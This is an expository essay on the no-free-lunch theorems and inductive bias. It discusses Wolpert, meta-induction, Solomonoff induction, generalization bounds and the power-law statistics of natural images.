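For the two oatmeal learners, every prior that favours the sensible learner has a mirror image that favours the contrary learner by the same amount. The mirror image swaps the weight of each of the eight completions with that of its opposite, in which all three labels are reversed, so the two priors are equally far from uniform. The earlier prior put half of the weight on the completion in which temperature determines taste. Its mirror image puts that half on the completion in which the cold bowl is tasty and the two hot ones are not, and the contrary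 learner then expects 2.25, as the sensible learner did before.

A record of which algorithms have worked on real problems does not supply the right prior. Wolpert points out that generalizing from such a record is itself learning, so the theorems apply again. He also finds it odd that scientists often argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or short descriptions, but never about whether to test a theory on new data. That practice must also correspond to some prior, which no one has managed to state.

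In 1995, Rao, Gordon and Spears objected that such sums ignore how probable each case is, and their objection applies to priors as much as to targets. In 2005, Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost distinguished the weak assumption that the problems we meet are unevenly spread from the strong assumption that we know the spread, at least implicitly and approximately. Wolpert is right that the weak assumption does not favour any learner. Giraud-Carrier and Provost reply that machine-learning researchers make the strong one anyway, and that the theorems are then of little relevance to their work.

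The disagreement seems to me to be about the strong assumption. Someone who has eaten many breakfasts will not find the two mirror-image priors equally credible. But past breakfasts count against the contrary prior only if they are some guide to the next one, and assuming that they are is Hume's circle again. The theorems cannot break this circle, but they make it no worse for machine learning than it already was for everyday inferences, such as expecting bread to nourish us.

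A related result does not require closure. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) show that an algorithm's biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero. They define its bias towards a target as its average success rate minus that of blind guessing. The biases cancel because the probabilities of the algorithm's choices add up to one. For example, if a learner chooses the temperature completion 65% of the time and blind guessing would choose it 12.5% of the time, the learner's bias towards it is 0.525, and its biases towards the other seven completions add up to −0.525.

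Montañez and colleagues stress that this holds for any distribution of data, but their sum keeps that distribution fixed while the target changes, so the data cannot carry information about which target is true. In ordinary learning the labels come from the target, so different targets produce different data. The researchers themselves say that all successful learning depends on this connection between data and target. Their result explains why a learner cannot favour every target at once, but it does not rule out a learner that favours the targets its data point to.

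### Uneven inputs

Inputs can be unevenly distributed as well as targets, as when a few kinds of email make up most of the mail. This affects ordinary error on fresh data, because common inputs seen in training are likely to appear again. It does not break the tie on unseen cases, since Schaffer's law holds whatever the probability of each input.

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, measure this unevenness by Rényi entropy:

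H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α),

where Q(x) is the probability of input x, and a smaller α makes rare inputs count for more. At α = 1 the formula gives way to its limit, the more familiar Shannon entropy, Σ Q(x) ln(1/Q(x)). The exponential of the entropy works as an effective number of inputs. For N equally likely inputs it is N. If one email makes up half of all mail and a hundred others share the rest equally, the effective number at α = 1 is 20, although there are 101 different emails.

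Their no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners with at most n₀ examples. If there are two labels and enough possible inputs, each such learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 for some target and some distribution with an effective number of at most 2n₀. The proof assigns equal probability to 2n₀ inputs and zero to the rest, then applies the textbook theorem. An uneven distribution of inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that learning succeeds unless the number of examples is also large compared with the effective number.

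Suzuki and Wang also prove an upper bound. For deterministic learners that ignore the order of their examples, a number of examples roughly proportional to the effective number is enough to make the generalization gap small, however large the hypothesis class. The constant of proportionality grows quickly as the required gap shrinks. The bound does not limit off-training-set error, so it is not a way around the no-free-lunch theorems. It applies even to a learner that memorises its examples and is wrong about everything else, whose gap can be small only if nearly all fresh data repeat what it has already seen. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can use the bound to explain the success of existing systems, because a reliable estimate of the entropy would take at least as much data as the learning itself.

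### Three meanings of a good bias

The theorems show that for any bias there are possible worlds in which it does harm. So if calling a bias good means that it helps in every possible world, no bias is good, and no evidence about our world could change that.

A more modest claim is that some bias is universally good in the sense that it helps across the tasks that arise in our world. The theorems do not rule out this claim, because our world now fixes P(f | d) in the sum and only the learner varies. Some learner must then have the lowest expected loss. With zero-one loss, such a learner predicts the most probable output at each unseen input. This does not show that a universally good bias exists, because the best learner's preferences might be just a long list of separate facts about oatmeal, faces and grammar. A universally good bias would have to be more general, such as a preference for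 smooth functions, and help with tasks that have little else in common. The answer also depends on which tasks count as arising in our world. Researchers publish a selection of problems, often chosen because some existing method could solve them.

Whether a bias is good can also depend on the learner's senses and goals. Goals determine how much each mistake counts in the sum. Suppose a hot, bright bowl has a 30% chance of being tasty. If all mistakes are equally bad, the learner should predict "not tasty". But if missing a good breakfast is five times as bad as eating a poor one, the expected loss from predicting "not tasty" is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, against 0.7 for "tasty", so the learner should predict "tasty". Senses determine what inputs the learner gets. A learner that cannot smell cannot distinguish the two kinds of hot, bright bowl, so a preference for rules about smell is useless to it, even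 in a world where smell determines taste.

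## Guarantees that hold whatever the world is like

### Algorithms that need a model

Learning theorists can prove that some methods are good without assuming anything about which target functions are probable. Their standard example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis in a given class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Risk maximization picks the one that makes the most. Wolpert's theorem implies that the two methods have the same average error on unseen inputs when all targets are weighted equally. Yet for any class of limited size, with enough data, risk minimization provably picks a hypothesis that performs nearly as well as the best in the class, while risk maximization picks one that performs nearly as badly as the worst.

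Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how both results can be true. The NFL theorems are about data-only algorithms, but risk minimization also needs a hypothesis class from the user, just as Bayes' rule needs a prior. They call such algorithms "model-dependent" and think they should be judged by whether they do as well as possible with whatever model the user supplies.

A user who always supplies the same hypothesis class in effect has an algorithm that takes only data as input, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. The algorithm that beats it on some task may also be risk minimization, but with a better class. Given enough data, though, no other algorithm using the same class can get a much lower error, so anyone with reason to trust the class also has reason to trust risk minimization.

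### A bound for finite classes

Suppose the examples come independently from one fixed source, and consider a single hypothesis that someone chose before seeing them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the probability that its error rate on n examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²). For a class H with |H| members, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H| · exp(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

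true error − error on the examples ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)), for every member of H.

Because the limit covers all the members at once, it also covers the one that a learner picks after seeing the data.

For example, a company might test 100 million candidate classifiers on 20,000 held-out examples, which played no part in building them. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. Then ln|H| is 18.4, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and the square root of 23.0/40,000 is 0.024. The company can be 99% confident that no candidate's true error is more than 2.4 percentage points above its test error. For a single candidate, the margin would be 1.1 points. Testing 100 million widens it only this much because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The wider margin is necessary because, if all 100 million guessed independently at random, the luckiest would get only about 48% of the examples wrong,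 two points below its true error rate of 50%.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a related bound, that the expected error of risk minimization is at most √(ln|H| / (2n)) above that of the best member of the class, or 2.1 points with these numbers. The same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that risk maximization comes equally close to the worst member. For many infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension or a similar measure replaces ln|H|.

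The bound is useless to a learner that excludes no functions. For the class of all 2^1024 functions of ten yes-or-no features, ln|H| is about 710. The average bound then falls below one half only with at least 1,420 examples, more than the 1,024 possible inputs.

The bound also depends on the source staying fixed. If the test images all come from one hospital and the classifier is then used at another with different scanners, the 2.4-point limit no longer applies. The bound also limits only the gap between the error on the test examples and the error on new examples from the same source. It holds equally for a classifier that gets 45% of the test examples wrong and one that gets 5% wrong.

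### Close to the best and close to the worst

Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that Wolpert's choice to count errors only on unseen inputs does not explain why these bounds are compatible with his theorem. With forty yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million examples, so few inputs repeat that including them changes the expected error by less than one in a million.

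This happens because, when all targets have equal weight, a class of moderate size almost certainly contains no hypothesis much better than guessing. Suppose we write down 100 million hypotheses about those forty features, and the target is then chosen at random from all possible functions. Almost certainly, every hypothesis will be right on between 49.999% and 50.001% of inputs. Risk minimization comes close to the best of them and risk maximization close to the worst, so both have an error of about one half.

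There are also targets on which risk maximization beats blind guessing and risk minimization does not. But if the bound is small, this can happen only when every member of the class has an error close to one half, so risk maximization gains almost nothing.

Similar reasoning separates cross-validation from anti-cross-validation. If cross-validation trains m methods on half of n examples and compares them on the other half, the method it selects has an expected error at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best one. For 100 methods and 20,000 examples, that is 1.5 percentage points. The same bound limits how far anti-cross-validation's choice falls below the expected error of the worst method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cannot imagine a condition under which anyone could prove an interesting guarantee for anti-cross-validation.

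This answers Wolpert convincingly for anyone who accepts the fixed source. But assuming a fixed source means assuming that new cases resemble old ones in some way, and Hume would ask what justifies that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that both the source and the class need their own justification, and that looking for one soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's problem.

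Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny, however, that users have to defend a general claim about the universe. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical slip. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default needs a good model of borrowers, not a theory of why nature is regular. This seems to describe practice correctly, but it doesn't explain why people so often have good models. They acknowledge this, and mention deep neural networks as a case where it is hard even to separate the method from the model.

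### Weighting methods by their record

Meta-induction, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed since 2008, does not need a fixed source. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) describes it as a game. In each round, K methods predict the next event, which is a number from 0 to 1. The meta-inductive predictor receives their predictions and past scores, then makes its own prediction. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as its distance from the event. The events can follow any sequence, including one an adversary chooses.

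Copying whichever method has done best so far can fail completely. Suppose two methods always disagree about a yes-or-no event, and the one with the better record is always wrong in the next round. When their records are tied, the copier follows the first method, which is then wrong. The copier is therefore wrong in every round, even though each method is right half the time.

Schurz's predictor takes a weighted average of the K methods' predictions. In the simplest version, each method starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the predictor multiplies that weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is a small positive number. A short proof gives an upper bound on the predictor's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best of the K methods on the same events.

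Let L be the predictor's total loss after n rounds, and L* the total loss of the best method. The weights add up to K at the start. At the end they add up to at least exp(−ηL*), the weight of the best method alone. But a round in which the predictor loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), provided that an average of several predictions never loses more than those predictions lose on average. The final total is therefore at most K · exp(−ηL + nη²/8). Since this must be at least exp(−ηL*),

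L − L* ≤ ln K / η + nη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / n). Dividing by n then gives an average regret of at most √(ln K / (2n)).

For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1.1%. If the best method scores 80%, the weighted average scores at least 78.9%, whatever the events were. Choosing this η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Schurz's version adjusts η during the game, and his bound of 1.77 · √(ln K / n) gives 2.7%. The 1.1% comes from the same expression as the average bound for risk minimization, with methods in place of hypotheses. But the guarantee here doesn't require later rounds to resemble earlier ones, because the predictor and its rivals face the same events.

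The proof also relies on averaging. If the predictor has to answer yes or no, an adversary who knows its rule can make it wrong every time. Schurz therefore uses a team of k predictors that split their answers between yes and no in roughly the right proportion. The bound then holds for the team's average score, with an extra regret of at most 1/(2k).

### Whether low regret justifies induction

Schurz believes that this result solves Hume's problem. Hans Reichenbach had argued in 1949 that induction is the best way to make predictions, but he could not rule out a clairvoyant who does better. A meta-inductive predictor can include the clairvoyant among its methods, and will give her most of the weight if her record is clearly the best. Weighting methods by their record is therefore never much worse than the best method available, and the proof requires no assumptions about the future. Schurz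 then adds an empirical premise, that scientific methods have had better records than prophecy or astrology, and concludes that we should go on favouring them. He claims only that this policy is optimal, since even the best available method may be bad in a chaotic world.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji objects with a version of Goodman's riddle. A method that has agreed with ordinary induction in every round so far, but will predict the opposite from tomorrow, has an equally good record and so gets the same weight. Schurz replies that nobody uses such methods. He adds that a version of the predictor can compete even with rivals that switch between its basic methods, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This result limits regret over a long game, but it gives no reason to prefer ordinary induction tomorrow if Shogenji's method is among the candidates.

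Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it justifies induction. The weighted predictor's expected loss, averaged over all sequences of yes-or-no events, is one half, the same as any other rule's. Suppose the events are coin tosses, and ten methods guess independently for 10,000 rounds. The luckiest will typically be right in about 50.8% of them, while the predictor's expected score is 50%, so its regret is not far below the 1.1% limit. The predictor still has a head-to-head free lunch, because its losses are correlated with those of the other methods so that none ever beats it by much. But Wolpert points out that, under conventional Bayesian decision theory, this is not a reason to prefer the predictor.

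He also considers the guarantees "quite weak" for actual science, where researchers revise theories only occasionally and compare only a few at a time. For three theories and twenty decisive experiments, the regret bound is 17 percentage points. Having few theories makes the bound tighter, but the predictor then has to match only the best of those few.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that the even average leaves out the cases that matter, because it gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences in which his predictor does better than the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many such sequences, and he thinks they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance, so he sees no reason to exclude them in advance. For finite games, he concedes that all methods tie under the even average when loss is the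 distance between the prediction and a yes-or-no outcome. He still defends his predictor because it scores highly in regular environments and loses little in hostile ones, and he says Wolpert's head-to-head advantage is close to this pattern.

They therefore largely agree about what the predictor achieves, and disagree about whether limiting regret is a reason to use it. It seems a good reason for someone who has no prior they trust, but someone who has one will expect to do at least as well by following that prior.

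### Methods outside the pool

The regret bound compares the predictor only with the methods in its pool. Belot (2020) proves in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that no method of predicting infinite binary sequences is best, and that for every method failure is incomparably more common than success. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, his results do not assume that all sequences are equally probable.

Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why every computable prediction rule fails on some sequence. For any rule that predicts the next binary digit from the earlier ones, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the rule predicts. But a computer that can run the rule can also generate this sequence, so another computable rule predicts it perfectly.

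Schurz can add this other rule to the pool, and his predictor will then do nearly as well as the rule on that sequence. But the predictor with the larger pool is a new method, and if it has to give definite answers, some further sequence defeats it. Solomonoff's mixture takes this enlargement to its limit by including all programs, weighted by their length. Schurz replies that methods nobody can consult are irrelevant to what we should do. That is reasonable advice for a forecaster, but it does not explain why the methods people can consult work as well as they do.

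If all ten methods in a pool guess at random, the bound still holds, but the weighted predictor is right only about half the time. Schurz himself says that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent candidates, and risk minimization likewise needs a class with at least one good hypothesis. The proofs give no reason to expect that the pool contains a competent method or the class a good hypothesis. Whether any available method is good depends on whether its bias matches the regularities in the world.

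## Weighting hypotheses by program length

### A prediction from every program

Solomonoff induction is the best-developed proposal for a universally good bias. It predicts with a mixture of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years after Solomonoff's 1964 paper.

The data arrive as a sequence of binary digits, which can encode text, images or labelled examples. Each program reads the digits so far and outputs a probability that the next one is 1. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 2^L strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The programming language must therefore not allow any program to be the beginning of another. If coin tosses generate a sequence of bits, the sequence begins with a particular L-bit program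 with probability 2^−L. It can't begin with two different programs, so the weights add up to at most 1.

Let p(x) be the probability that program p gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the digits of x in turn. Solomonoff's mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)) · p(x), summed over all programs p.

The mixture predicts the next digit by averaging the programs' predictions, with each program's share proportional to 2^(−L(p)) · p(x). A program therefore has a large share if it is short and gave a high probability to the digits seen so far.

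Suppose there are only two programs. A 5-bit program treats every digit as a fair coin toss, and a 10-bit program always assigns probability 1 to the next digit being 1. The coin-toss program starts with 32 times the weight of the other, so the mixture gives the first digit a 52% chance of being 1. Each observed 1 halves the coin-toss program's weight and leaves the other unchanged. After five 1s, the weights are equal and the mixture gives the next digit a 75% chance of being 1. After ten 1s, the chance is 98%.

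The full mixture also contains programs that work like Goodman's "grue", predicting 1 up to some step t and 0 after that. Such a program normally has to encode t. If t is a typical number near a million, this takes about twenty bits, so the program's weight is about a million times smaller than that of the program that always predicts 1, although both fit all the data so far.

### A limit on the excess loss

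The main guarantee for this mixture is about log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the digit that occurred has a loss of log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit if q was 0.5, 0.15 bits if 0.9 and 6.6 bits if 0.01. Since the probabilities of successive digits multiply, the losses add, and a program's total loss on x is log₂(1/p(x)).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a proof that takes one line. The sum ξ(x) includes the term 2^−L · p(x) for any particular program p of length L, and no term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

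log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/p(x)) ≤ L.

The mixture's regret against a program is therefore at most the program's length in bits. For a program with some other weight w, the bound is log₂(1/w).

For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 at every step of a million-digit sequence. The program loses about 152,000 bits in total, and the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more, or a thousandth of a bit per digit. If the program instead predicts every digit correctly with certainty, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

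The limit holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses. It doesn't grow with the amount of data, whereas the limit on the total regret of Schurz's predictor grew with the square root of the number of rounds. But it isn't useful for short sequences. On 500 digits, a predictor that always answers "50%" loses only 500 bits, so a limit of 1,000 excess bits doesn't guarantee doing any better than that.

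If a computable process generates the data, possibly with random noise, the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg points out that this assumes the world is limited to computable processes, and that it is hard to say whether it is. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature does not share statisticians' computational limits.

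### Free lunches in classification

A classifier gets no feedback after training, so a limit on its total loss over a sequence does not determine how many unseen labels it will get wrong. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter study this case in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. The inputs are all n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner sees all but k of the labels. If the target is drawn from Solomonoff's prior and n is large enough, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below one half.

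Their learner predicts 1 for all unseen inputs if every training label was 1. Otherwise it predicts all 0s or all 1s, whichever has the lower expected error on the unseen inputs, and that error is at most one half. When every training label is 1, only 2^k targets remain. One is the function that is 1 everywhere, whose prior probability stays above a fixed δ > 0 however large n becomes. The others have a 0 somewhere among the unseen inputs, and their combined probability shrinks to zero as n grows because their programs must specify where the 1s stop. The overall expected error is therefore at most (1 − δ)/2 plus a term that vanishes as n grows, so it eventually falls below one half.

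The whole gain comes from one extremely simple target, and Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result "extremely weak". They have a more useful result for a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If a random fraction θ of N inputs is available for training, and θ is small, the learner's error on the unseen inputs is at most about

2K / (θN),

where K is the complexity of the target in bits, given the inputs. With a million inputs, 50,000 training labels and a 500-bit target, this comes to 2%. The exact bound also contains constants, which they put at 100 to 500 bits each, and these could raise it to about 4%. Under an even average over all targets, the error would be 50%.

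The training inputs need to be well spread. In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, gets the label 0 every time. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If a coin toss decides which labels the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. (With so few inputs the choice of programming language matters a great deal, so they recommend imagining the same example with more than a thousand.)

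### Simple functions that are hard to search

The same prior gives much less help in search. Under the no-free-lunch theorem for search, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if functions with the same values in a different order are equally probable. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove that a prior based on program length violates this condition when there are enough points. A function that is 1 at the first point and 0 elsewhere has a short program of fixed length. If the 1 is at an arbitrary point among a million, the program needs about twenty more bits to specify its position, so the function is about a million times less probable. Some algorithms therefore find the maximum sooner than others on average.

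But every algorithm's expected number of evaluations still grows in proportion to the number of points, because of functions with a single 1, which Everitt and colleagues call needle-in-a-haystack functions. They are simple, since specifying the needle's position among a million points takes about twenty bits, whereas specifying a typical yes-or-no function on those points takes about a million. However, an evaluation that misses the needle rules out only one point, so if all positions are equally likely, any search needs about 500,000 evaluations on average. If one percent of the prior consists of needle functions with evenly spread positions, the overall average is at least 5,000 evaluations, and at least 50,000 with ten million points.

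Everitt and colleagues' second argument covers any computable search algorithm. A short program can simulate the algorithm on every function and output the one on which it performs worst. However many points there are, this function is therefore about as simple as the algorithm and keeps a fixed share of the prior. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, that share is around 2^−100. They acknowledge that with constants this small the result is mainly of theoretical interest, and that some algorithms may still be much better than others.

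Needle functions are easy for a classifier, because answering 0 everywhere is wrong on only one input in a million. Search is harder because it has to find that one input. A preference for short programs can therefore be a good bias for one goal and of little use for another in the same world.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language. Suppose an interpreter for language B takes 1,000 bits to write in language A. Putting the interpreter in front of a B program lets it run in A and makes it at most 1,000 bits longer. Switching from B to A therefore adds at most 1,000 bits to the regret bound, which is negligible over a million digits. But the switch can change the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by a factor of 2^1000 or more, and a learner with twenty digits of data will then predict whatever the language favours.

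Sterkenburg explains that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages and then consider ever longer sequences, the two complexities per digit converge, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two languages whose complexities for it differ by any amount. Even with two fixed languages and endless data, the two mixtures' predictions need not converge on every sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any chosen finite length. In some language, therefore, Solomonoff induction initially assigns a probability close to 1 to a run of forty-nine 1s being followed by a 0, and the regret bound holds in that language too.

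Any prior can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions, because a hypothesis with probability 1/8 can be given a three-bit code and one with probability 1/1,024 a ten-bit code. Someone who gives "all emeralds are grue" a probability of one half can describe it in one bit and truthfully claim to prefer short descriptions. The twenty extra bits in the switching program above came from our choice of language. In a language with that switch built in, the program that never switches would need the extra bits instead.

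Proponents say the bias is universal because it favours structure in general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes Solomonoff induction as assuming only that the environment has some type of structure. This is correct in the long run, since every computable pattern has positive weight and enough data will reveal it. With limited data, which types of structure the learner expects first depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

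Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the guarantees. The proof of the regret bound works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1. He also cites a theorem that mixtures using any computable positive weights form the same family of predictors as mixtures weighted by program length in the various universal languages. The predictor is reliable because it never excludes a computable pattern. Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they eventually become small. But this still allows any ranking of the first billion programs, which are the ones likely to matter in practice.

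### What a computable version loses

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs never produce their next prediction, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify all the programs that run forever. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights as their output appears, so that its estimate of ξ(x) only rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates and can move in either direction, so the user never knows how close it is to the exact answer.

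Putnam showed how to build, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that defeats it. On a million digits of that sequence, the predictor loses at least a million bits, while a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own code loses none. Sterkenburg concludes that a universal method cannot meet two reasonable requirements at once: learning every computable pattern and being computable itself.

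Levin's version is meant to avoid the conflict by requiring only that a computer can approximate the probabilities of whole sequences from below. The mixture meets this requirement, but a computer cannot approximate its predictions from below. If it could, it could also output 1s until the predicted probability of another 1 rose above one half, output a 0, and repeat. The predicted probability must eventually rise, because the mixture learns every computable pattern, including an endless run of 1s. This procedure would therefore produce a computable sequence on which the mixture is wrong infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee of convergence.

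A practical substitute limits each program's running time. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that divides computing time among programs in proportion to their weights. It can compete with any short, fast program, but its running time is exponential in that program's length. Matching a 1,000-bit program would take about 2^1000 times that program's own running time. A mixture over a limited list of fast programs is feasible and keeps the regret bound, but only against the programs on the list, as with Schurz's pool of methods.

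Many researchers nevertheless regard Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues name Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Sterkenburg among the critics of this view. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction in some language, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He also reports a dilemma from a 2023 paper by Neth. When critics object that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, proponents point to computable approximations. When critics object that it depends on the choice of language, proponents reply that different choices agree in the long run. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run, so proponents cannot use both answers.

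The guarantee also depends on log loss. If the predictor must answer 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, some sequence makes it wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that no program can generate this sequence when the predictor is Solomonoff's, so it is unlikely to arise naturally. They suspect that a bound for such losses exists but have not proved one.

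### Length relative to what a learner already has

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists. They instead use accessibility, which is how short a program can be when it may use everything the learner already has. For example, someone starting with nothing would need the full text of *Hamlet* to specify the play. Someone with decompression software would need only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart just the title.

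They call the learner's existing information its information vantage point, and represent it as a store of data q that every program can read. Let M^q(x) be the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to x when its programs can read q. A programming language that the learner knows is part of q, so using it adds to a program's length only the few bits needed to point to its interpreter. If two people favour different languages, induction with both interpreters in q does nearly as well as induction with either language.

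Their main theorem limits the regret against any rival predictor with code p:

regret ≤ I + a constant, where I = log₂ M^(p,q)(x) − log₂ M^q(x).

M^(p,q) is the same mixture, except that its programs can read the rival's code as well as q. I is how many bits of loss this code would save the learner on data x, and Ebtekar and colleagues interpret it as the information the code holds about the data beyond what is in q. A learner that could read the rival's code could run the rival, so it would lose at most a constant more than the rival. The actual learner loses I bits more than this code-reading learner, so its regret is at most I plus the constant.

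This bound can be far smaller than the length of the rival's code. Suppose the code has a 300-bit forecasting routine and a million random digits for breaking ties. The older bound allows a regret of about 1,000,300 bits. The random digits contain no information about the data, so the new bound is about 300 bits. If the million digits are instead a copy of the data, the new bound can be as large as a million bits, and the rival will predict far better.

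Under a second theorem, nobody can create such information from nothing. If a program of r bits writes the rival's code, using q and any number of coin tosses, the expected value of I is at most r plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this bound by twenty bits is at most about one in a million, so a programmer can beat the learner substantially only by having information that the learner lacks.

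### Whether this answers the language objection

The theorem gives a good reason for choosing one language over another. The older theory gave a learner no reason to avoid a language in which all its useful methods were a million bits long. Ebtekar and colleagues would tell the learner to use a language in which the methods it could actually write are short, because those are the rivals that matter to it. Schurz made a similar argument when he dismissed methods that nobody can consult, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge him as an inspiration.

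But the choice of q is still a choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues note in an appendix that any finite store of information can be built into another universal computer, and that their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that computer. A bad starting store can therefore cause the same problem as Leike and Hutter's bad priors. If the store makes grue-like rules short, the learner will predict that emeralds are about to turn blue. The theorem guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as any rival it could write from the same store, but this is worth little if all those rivals share the mistake. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure the method will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will be much better.

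A learner can use the same past experience in two ways. Suppose the experience is a million 0s. If the learner treats them as the earlier part of the sequence, it will be almost certain that the next digit is 0. If it puts them in q and starts a new sequence, it will still give 1 a substantial probability, because a short program that begins with 1 is as available as before. Both methods satisfy the theorem, but they are compared with different predictors. The first does better in total if the old pattern continues, while the second limits the regret on each new task separately.

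"Accessible" also has an unusual meaning here, since a short program counts as accessible no matter how long it takes to run. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computing time even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The theorem assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited time, so its guarantee does not apply to real learners.

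The language objection therefore now applies to the choice of starting point. This is progress, because a learner's starting information is a fact about its history that people can investigate, whereas nothing in the older theory favoured one universal language over another. But the theorem does not explain why the methods accessible to us should suit the world, which depends on how we came to have them and what regularities the data contain.

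## Power laws and other regularities in natural data

Whether a bias suits our world depends on what regularities the world has. Many of the regularities that researchers have measured in photographs and text are power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. Some of these power laws show that natural data are far from uniformly random, but others would appear even in uniformly random data.

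### The spectrum of a photograph

Any black-and-white photograph is a sum of waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the viewer's visual field. The power spectrum shows how much the waves of each frequency add to the variation in brightness. If every pixel has an independent random brightness, the spectrum is flat, because waves of all frequencies add equally to this variation on average.

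Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece, without buildings or roads, and argued that such images are not random patterns. Measurements from that time showed their power falling roughly as one over the square of the frequency. In the 1990s Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, took seventy photographs in a New Jersey wood and found

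S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

where S(k) is the power at spatial frequency k and A is a constant. The formula fits over a range in which the highest frequency is about 300 times the lowest. When the stripes are ten times finer, the power is about 65 times lower.

Because fine detail is so weak, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. In a large scene with exactly this spectrum, averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels would only about halve the variance, whereas with independent pixels it would divide the variance by 1,024. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes an experiment in which people used this similarity to guess missing pixels in a picture with sixteen grey levels. Their success rate implied that a pixel carries about 1.4 bits of information instead of 4, as if they were choosing between fewer than three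 levels.

If the power of each wave falls as 1/k², the statistics also stay the same when you zoom in or out. The number of different waves between one frequency and its double grows as k², which cancels the fall in power, so every doubling of frequency contributes the same variance. Ruderman and Bialek find this scale invariance plausible because scenes contain objects at all distances, so no particular size should stand out.

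They turned the camera until no nearby object was in the frame and kept it nearly level to avoid sky and ground, which may have biased their sample. Field conceded that his six scenes might be a biased sample too. But the pattern also appears outside woods. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, cite Ruderman's later remark that the image sets that show it were all taken in different environments. They also cite Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who found power laws in standard machine-learning collections of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects.

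When images have such a spectrum, learners that predict pixels no longer all have the same average error, as they do under the no-free-lunch theorems. If the correlation between neighbouring pixels is 0.9, a learner that copies the neighbouring pixel has a mean squared error of 0.2 times the variance. One that always guesses the average brightness has an error equal to the variance, and one that predicts a dark pixel next to a light one has an error of 3.8 times the variance.

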